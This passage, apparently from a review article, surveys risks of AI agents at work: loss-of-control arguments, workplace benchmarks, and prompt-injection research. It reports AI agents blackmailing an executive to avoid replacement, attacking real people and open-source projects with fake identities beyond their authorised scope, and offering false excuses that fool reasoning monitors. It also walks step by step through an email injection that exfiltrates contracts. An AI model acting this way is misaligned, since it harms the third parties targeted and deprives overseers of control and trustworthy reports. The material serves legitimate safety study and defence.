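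Kapoor and Narayanan see the same events mainly as a security failure, and think that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. But they concede that in their earlier essay they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This concession is substantial because an AI developer has to run its newest models before anyone knows how they behave, so it can't protect itself by waiting until a product is proven, as a hospital can.

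They also think these incidents support their view that dangers will emerge gradually. The behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. That is reassuring about those agents but weaker evidence about concealment in general, because investigators can only study the cases they find.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that "rogue" misleadingly compares AI agents to people. In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write at length about loss of control often fail to say what control is. An opinion article on military AI, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026), usefully distinguishes an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention, and a system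 that nobody can bring back under control. The fifth step requires the last of these, and an unauthorised action that people then contain falls well short of it.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts that Bengio chaired, took an intermediate position before these events. It said that agents' autonomy made it harder for people to intervene before a failure caused harm. It judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

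Daryl Flack of the security firm Avella told ITPro that people should not confuse controlled demonstrations with evidence that systems are about to operate at scale beyond human control. His warning applies strongly to the fourth and fifth steps, which depend on real defences and responses. It applies less to the earlier steps, because controlled tests are one of the few safe ways to learn whether models pursue unintended goals or conceal them.

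The case for this route would be stronger if agents showed the same unintended goal in unrelated tasks, or if they resisted a valid order to stop when resisting did not help them complete the task. It would be weaker if there were evidence that detection improves faster than concealment.

### Dependence that people cannot undo

The remaining route is a gradual accumulation of smaller harms, which requires neither an attacker nor an agent with bad goals. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts this route with a sudden AI takeover. In the gradual scenario, the harms weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

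In business, such a decline might begin when the shop lets an agent handle its refunds. After a year, it no longer employs anyone who knows how to do the work. Its competitors do the same to keep their prices down. Its suppliers and bank also hand work to agents, and the agents increasingly deal with one another. When something goes wrong, switching them off would cost each firm more than putting up with the fault. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* feared that people would lose track of "millions of autonomous AI agents" whose combined behaviour nobody had intended.

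Bengio and colleagues argue that competition favours more autonomous systems even when everyone would be safer without them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to work largely in the other direction, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They predict that supervising AI will become a larger part of people's jobs. But they describe social media as an exception, where companies neglected safety partly because social harms are so hard to trace to a particular product. A gradual loss of skill across an industry would also be much harder to trace than a wrong refund.

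Narayanan and Kapoor's other main objection is that new technology spreads slowly. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electricity. In a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry but expects AI's largest effects to take decades because of the many bottlenecks between capability and impact. This is a stronger reply to predictions of sudden disaster than to Kasirzadeh, who already assumes a slow decline. Narayanan and Kapoor take such gradual harms seriously but think they are unlikely to be existential.

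Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people should keep some control from the start. They reviewed the benefits and risks of agents at five levels of autonomy and concluded that the risk to people rises as users give up control. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that people can reliably override.

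Unlike Feng and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set. An unattended refund agent with a fixed set of tools would not qualify, but a coding agent might, even with a programmer watching it.

To support human control, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example is good evidence for independent human checks but less direct evidence about AI agents, since those computers reported an attack but had no authority to respond.

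Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to stay in control, but they doubt that having a person approve every action can achieve this. They argue that the reviewer will either approve actions without properly checking them or slow the system so much that a less safe competitor replaces it. They prefer monitoring, automatic limits and reversible actions. Mitchell and colleagues do not insist on a person approving every step either, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears from the papers' titles.

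A company can test its dependence on its agents by switching them off for a day. The article in Eurasia Review proposes a similar standard for defence organisations, which should be able to stop unauthorised actions within the time a mission allows. It describes a hypothetical logistics operator who suspends an agent and sees a confirmation on screen while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. Even stopping all the agents may not be enough. Molyneux warns that a company restoring its systems from a backup may also restore an attacker's accounts and permissions.

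### Acting without a reliable probability

Bengio and colleagues think that the probability of losing control of advanced AI is very hard to estimate, but that the result could be as bad as human extinction. They therefore invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that people should not run potentially catastrophic experiments before carefully evaluating the risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the probability is unknown, but they would rather respond by strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. They argue that the chance of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated from past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, or calculated, as a poker player does with the odds of a hand. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning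 researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10%, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such figures only personal judgments.

This disagreement matters less for ordinary business agents than for the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues suggest making agents safer by limiting what they know, what they can do and how far ahead they plan. They also propose that a separate AI system, which explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, should check an agent's actions. The kettle agent has few permissions and finishes its work in minutes, so it already meets the conditions on actions and planning, although its model may know a great deal about subjects other than kettles.

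The two sides differ more over who should have powerful models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer a critic who thinks cyber and biological risks justify restricting what companies may release. They worry that limiting the spread of AI would concentrate it in fewer hands. If it did, more firms would rely on the same model, which would raise ρ in the calculation above. But making powerful models widely available to reduce the risk of shared failure may increase the risk of attack, because attackers can use them too.

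## Experiments on how agents perform and behave at work

The arguments about catastrophe rest on the assumptions that agents can do long, difficult jobs and will sometimes do them in ways nobody authorised. Researchers can test both assumptions in artificial workplaces, where a wrong payment loses no real money. Some experiments measure whether agents finish the work, and others measure how they go about it.

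### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated small software company with its own code repository, file store, project planner and chat system. A language model plays the agent's colleagues. The agent receives one of 175 tasks in ordinary English, and may have to write code, fill in a spreadsheet or ask the right colleague for missing information. The tasks took about 3,000 hours to prepare and draw on a US government database of what people in different jobs do.

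Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points. Short programs check most of them, for example by testing whether a server that the agent had to start is running. A language model judges work that has no single right answer. The score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns four points out of five scores 0.4, and the fifth point would take it to 1.

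In December 2024 the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks. A later revision of the paper added newer models. The best of these, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks, with an average score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses.

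The agents did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, where many models completed no tasks. Xu and colleagues suspect the reason is that public code is plentiful, while companies keep their spreadsheets and expense claims private. If so, an agent's strong coding results are weak evidence of whether it can handle the work of an accounts department.

Some of the failures would be strange in a person. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, and the agent marked the task as finished without contacting her. Other agents got stuck because they could not close a welcome message. One could not find the person it needed in the company chat, so it renamed another user to match, much like the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner".

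Xu and colleagues did not test human professionals on the same tasks, so nobody knows what a good employee would score. Each agent's score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks in one harness and 4.0% in another. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on the same simulated company to test agents with a much larger set of tools.

### Customers who leave things out

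*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Salesforce researchers, tested agents on work closer to the kettle refund. The researchers filled two copies of Salesforce's customer-record software with invented data, one for a firm that sells to other businesses and one for a firm that sells to consumers. They wrote 100 questions for each of 19 tasks in each copy. The tasks cover four skills: following a set procedure, checking a case against company policy, finding answers in text and querying the database. Where a task has one right answer, such as the correct queue for a complaint, the agent must match it exactly. For written answers, the score measures how much the agent's wording overlaps with a reference answer.

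Every task comes in two forms. In one, the agent gets all the details in a single message. In the other, a language model plays a user who reveals them a little at a time, as real customers do, and the agent has to ask for the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best overall.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | All details in one message | Details revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to businesses, all four skills | 54.1% | 35.1% |
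| Sales to consumers, all four skills | 58.3% | 30.0% |
| Sales to businesses, set procedures only | 83.0% | 54.5% |
| Sales to consumers, set procedures only | 90.0% | 40.0% |

In the paper's summary, the score falls from about 58% to 35%, but the two figures come from different copies of the software. Within the consumer copy, the score roughly halves. Huang and colleagues read 20 of the failed conversations and found that in nine the agent had never obtained all the information it needed. The simulated user was at fault in only one. A shop that tested its refund agent on tidy, complete complaints could therefore badly misjudge how the agent would handle its customers.

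Huang and colleagues also had users ask for information they were not entitled to, such as another customer's order details or the firm's unpublished pricing rules. Under the standard instructions, no model refused more than 3% of these requests. When the researchers added an instruction to decline such requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24%, but its score on legitimate questions fell from 39% to 33%. GPT-4o mini refused the most, at 63%, and was among the weakest at the work itself.

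The near-zero figure looks slightly worse than it is because the standard instructions did not mention confidentiality. A new employee without instructions might also send out a price list, though probably not a stranger's phone number. The result after the added instruction is more worrying, because a firm could reasonably expect one clear sentence to be enough.

### Doing the same job twice

Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests, and the percentages are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. A more recent paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It used 165 general research tasks from a test called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which agents change bookings and issue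 refunds. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but the paper left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, because an average success rate hides a difference that matters to a business. They measure consistency as

C = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

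Suppose two refund agents both have an 80% success rate. The first always handles 80 kinds of case correctly and always fails at 20 others, so C is 1. The shop can find those 20 and send them to an employee. The second succeeds four times out of five at every kind of case, so C is 0.36, and the shop cannot tell in advance which refund will go wrong. If its runs are independent, the second agent has only a 33% chance of getting a given case right five times out of five, but a 99.97% chance of getting it right at least once, so a demonstration that shows the best of several attempts would make the less consistent agent look nearly perfect.

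Consistency was low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task.

Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail one time in five, changed the format of data and reworded instructions without changing their meaning. Most agents coped well with the broken tools, but many did worse with reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on the research tasks they were not noticeably better at telling which of their own answers were wrong. Agents need this ability if a company wants them to pass doubtful cases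 to people.

On the customer-service tasks, the most common rule violation was getting an amount of money wrong. Recent models committed fewer violations, and most were not severe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

These findings suit Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the paper's authors, who have argued elsewhere that unreliable AI will spread slowly. The study used only one harness for each test, and a language model judged the breaches. Combining the measures differently might also show more progress. But the paper's practical advice does not depend on the exact scores. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to an employee but unfit to work alone.

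Agents can be much more consistent when they have a clear target and can keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. The newer model's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

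AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, and a configuration error gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time could also easily succeed in twelve runs out of twelve. Even so, agents can sometimes complete long jobs, although errors can compound over many steps. These agents lost only time when an intrusion attempt failed, whereas a refund agent may get just one chance to pay the right amount.

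### The blackmail experiment

Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent could score well on all their reliability measures while pursuing goals that its user did not intend. They did not test for this.

The best-known experiment on conduct is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models from Anthropic and other developers control of email at a fictional company. Each agent had a business goal and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the agent read that the company's new direction conflicted with its goal and that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair, though nobody told the agent to use this information.

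Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other scenarios, agents leaked confidential documents to a competitor or, in the most extreme case, took an action that would have led to an executive's death. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces passages of Anthropic's account, including its general finding that models from every major developer tested did such things at least some of the time.

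The researchers then changed the story to find out what had caused the behaviour. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals could lead to harmful acts on its own. When the researchers removed both, the harmful acts disappeared in nearly every model, which rules out the simplest explanation, that a model will use compromising information whenever it comes across some. Telling the agents directly not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

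An obvious objection is that the researchers' scenario steered the agent toward using the affair as leverage. The affair, the replacement and the deadline all appeared within a handful of emails, and the agent had few other ways to avoid being replaced. Models also learn from a lot of fiction, in which characters usually exploit such secrets.

Anthropic accepted much of this. It said it had deliberately forced a choice between failure and harm, and that placing the important facts so close together might have made blackmail unusually prominent as an option. It replied that a company should look for such failures before they occur in use, and that agents will meet more unusual situations as businesses give them more work and more access. The researchers also took the variety of harmful acts and apparent motives as a sign that the problem went beyond one contrived plot. At the time, Anthropic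 knew of no such case in a real deployment of its own or anyone else's models.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious exercise. But a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what produced its action, and the same caution applies to Anthropic's claim that the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning".

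### The 122 runs of July 2026

A year later, agents deceived people during an experiment that did not involve blackmail or replacement. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having agents search them for a protected piece of data, and it tested seven models over 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff found after a security alert on 28 July that agents in ten of the runs had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

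| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and depended on people being careful.

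AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block this kind of dangerous activity. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described the episode as AISI accidentally attacking other organisations with the safety filters turned off. Because AISI's agents already had internet access, they did not break out of a sandbox, unlike OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face breach earlier that month.

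The instructions were also flawed. According to OpenAI, they listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify what the agents could do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task could not be solved within its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push agents towards less acceptable methods, but it does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

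Nine runs out of 43 do not establish a general rate of about 21% for Mythos 5. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. That agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the ten runs were not independent observations.

A week before the alert, AISI had reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, but it had not expected agents to go as far as deceiving members of the public.

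### Running the incident again

AISI (2026) published a follow-up in October, explaining that the behaviour mattered beyond testing because people increasingly give agents long tasks without supervision. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original test as a simulation. They gave the model a standard summary of what it had supposedly done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm.

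Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it had said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it frequently concluded on invalid grounds that the targets were part of the simulation. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to clarify that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model never made the opposite error of wrongly arguing that its targets were real.

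Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own investigation, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time when restarted from a particular point in the original run, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The rate is so high partly because the replay begins after the agent has failed at other approaches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 original runs. The replay is better evidence for comparing the models, since all four started from the same point.

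Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, although Mythos 5 was the most extreme. They also point out that when a company monitors agents by reading their reasoning, the monitor may accept a plausible but false excuse that an agent writes down before it acts.

### GPT-6 Astra

Before the follow-up appeared, AISI had built a separate test for this type of failure in a closed simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 28 September. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, in which malicious code reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The simulated targets were outside the scope of the task, and AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers.

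AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear wording does not explain all of the behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A shop could easily create the same situation by setting its approval system to answer routine requests automatically.

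OpenAI got the opposite result in its own tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on the blog of the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also says that its evaluations as a whole show Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI and OpenAI could both be right, because they used different tests, and a model may respect a clearly marked boundary in one kind of task but cross a less familiar one in another. A buyer who saw only one of these comparisons might be confident about which model is safer, even though the other comparison supports the opposite conclusion.

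### From a test to a product in use

A conduct experiment usually puts an agent in a situation where misbehaviour is possible and tempting, then counts how often it occurs. To estimate the risk in a deployed product, a company would need two more numbers. Roughly,

harmful acts per task = q × r × s,

where q is the chance that a task produces such a situation, r is the chance that the agent then acts harmfully, and s is the chance that the product's safeguards fail to stop it. The 29.2% for Astra is an estimate of r. Suppose that safeguards fail one time in ten. If one task in 100,000 creates a comparable temptation, the result is about three harmful acts in ten million tasks. If one task in 100 does, it is about three in 10,000. The experiment cannot say which is closer, and a refund agent with no access to the internet or to code might have a q of practically zero for this particular attack.

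Switching off safeguards is reasonable if the purpose is to learn what the model itself will do, but it also removes s from the calculation. AISI says that the configurations it tested in July were not commercially available, and Help Net Security's report on Astra notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the behaviour AISI saw. An ordinary customer has more reason to be reassured by this than a developer that runs its own models internally with fewer restrictions.

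The agent's apparent awareness of the test makes r itself uncertain. AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra results. An agent might attack more freely because it sees signs in the environment that nobody will suffer, or behave better because it sees signs that somebody is watching. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and found that it could identify the institute by name and infer the identity of one of the human operators. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

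*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect an agent that behaves correctly in testing and misbehaves only in use. This is true only because of how the survey defines such an agent. The agents in these experiments misbehaved during tests, sometimes while stating that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret, because the agent may still misbehave in use.

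Showing that a failure is rare also takes many runs. If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The five models that had no failures in AISI's July test had 44 runs between them, which is compatible with a shared failure rate of nearly 7%. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

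To show that its agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one task in 10,000, a business would need about 30,000 runs without one. Those runs would cost $126,000 at the $4.20 per task that Gemini 2.5 Pro cost in the simulated software company, or about $5 million at the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to break into AISI's network. The business would have to repeat the runs whenever a new model, tool or set of instructions changed how the agent worked.

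## Experiments on agents misled by what they read

Business agents spend much of their time reading text from strangers, some of whom may hide instructions in it (prompt injection) to exploit the agents' access. By contrast, nobody outside AISI was trying to steer the agents that attacked real people in July 2026.

### An email that gives orders

Suppose the shop connects an agent to its shared mailbox. The agent can read incoming email, search company files and send messages. An attack might go like this:

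1. The attacker sends what looks like a complaint about a kettle. In text too faint for a person to notice, the email also asks the reader to find the shop's supplier contracts and send them to an outside address.
2. An employee asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail. The harness fetches the messages and adds them to the prompt, including the hidden text.
3. The model returns a tool call that searches the company files for contracts. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the prompt.
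4. The model returns a second tool call, which sends the contracts to the attacker. The mail system accepts it because the agent's credential is valid.
5. The model returns a summary of the mail, which mentions an unhappy customer and a cracked kettle.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, trace the problem to the fact that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. A well-written database program avoids this by sending the command and a customer's name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. In a prompt, everything arrives as one sequence of text. Developers mark which parts come from the user and train models to give those parts priority, but the training only makes models more likely to do so.

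A rule to ignore all instructions in email would not work either, because the shop wants the agent to act on some of them, such as a customer's request to send a replacement to her office.

The contracts in the example could be stolen because the agent had access to company files, read email from outsiders and could send messages. Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but an agent that can't send anything may still delete records or issue refunds because a stranger told it to.

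### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before language models. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected directory where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", meaning a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

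Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which untrusted content leads the agent to act with the user's authority. They point out that an inbox the agent has permission to read can also carry hostile instructions, so checking the agent's credential isn't enough. They argue that each tool call needs a check on whose authority it uses and whether the content that prompted it was allowed to do so.

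In 2025 the security company Aim Security reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker steal confidential information by sending an email. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's email and documents. The attacker's email contained hidden instructions, and the employee who received it did not need to open it. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents. The instructions then caused Copilot to put confidential information into the web address of an image. When the employee's software automatically requested the image, the information went to the attacker.

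Microsoft had filters for planted instructions and outside links, but the researchers bypassed both. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers. Copilot had no tool for sending data to outsiders, so a review of its tools alone could easily have missed the flaw.

### From fixed attacks to public competitions

AgentDojo was an early attempt to measure the problem in realistic work. Debenedetti and colleagues built a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank, and wrote 97 tasks for agents to do. They combined the tasks with attackers' goals, such as stealing a security code, to make 629 test cases. They used ordinary software to check whether each attack had succeeded, because an attack that fooled the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

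The 2024 models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, but results varied widely. GPT-4o followed the planted instructions 92% of the time in the Slack workspace, but it never completed a particular travel attack that required two unrelated actions. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too. Most of the attacks used fixed text, and even the strongest version of the test only chose the best of four wordings for each case.

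Attackers are more dangerous when they can see how an agent responds and try again. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a month-long competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AISI. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated business settings, for prizes worth $171,800. Participants received immediate feedback and could change their approach. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules at least once in every type of situation.

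Direct attacks, in which the participant wrote to the agent as its user, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect attacks, which reached the agent through outside content, succeeded in 27.1%. For attacks aimed at forbidden actions rather than forbidden text, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, a much newer model, which resisted attacks well in chat but did worse when they arrived through tools.

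Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. After one attack, models broke the rules in 20–60% of the situations, depending on the model. Within ten attacks, most models broke them in nearly all the situations. This is a severe test, since every attack had already worked at least once.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition devoted to indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful act and, in most scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final message. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

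Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause. They could also try as often as they liked, although each attempt gave the agent only one turn. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

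Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Participants found 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This gives some support to the concern that one attack could hit many firms at once, even if they use different models.

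### What an attack rate counts

The published rates for Claude Opus 4.5 in the rows below range from 0.5% to 63%, but they measure different things.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Replay of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one strong attack | 4.7% |
| Same benchmark, ten attempts allowed | 33.6% |
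| Same benchmark, 100 attempts allowed | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, no added safeguards | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards | 1.4% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports benchmark success rates of 4.7% for a single attempt and 63% for 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. The lower actual rate suggests that attacks almost always fail in some situations but succeed quickly in others. A company can learn little from an average about which kind of situation its own agent is in.

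VentureBeat reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when it operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The design of the agent also matters. Goel built a simple agent without mitigations on GPT-5.1, and it followed instructions planted in code files in nine runs out of ten. The test was small, but a company that builds its own agent shouldn't assume it will match the developer's published figures.

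### Training and filters

Developers train models to resist planted instructions and add filters that look for them before the model acts. In AgentDojo, a filter cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks. Another defence had the model choose its tools before reading any outside content, so that an agent asked to summarise email would have no tool for sending it. This defence cut the rate to 7.5% and worked best when the user needed only to read. It could not help in the 17% of test cases where the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack.

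A defence that stops known attacks may still fail against attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

Newer models have improved. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 using 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose attacks that had worked across several models, so the results are better evidence of broad progress than of the exact gap between competitors.

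Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers that improve through trial and error. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on.

| Type of work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 of 40, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 of 14, 1 of 14 |
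| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 of 129, 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, the attacking software had practised on earlier models rather than on Opus 5. The safeguards in the browser test combined a filter on incoming text with an automated check on outgoing actions. They reduced the share of successful browser attacks on Claude Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero.

No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but the true share of similar scenarios that an attacker could break may still be as high as about 2.3%. Attacks can also succeed more often when the attacker has a different goal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in documents used to prepare compliance paperwork, and the attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average. Only 2% of attempts to extract data worked, so other kinds of attack must have succeeded much more often.

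### Thousands of messages

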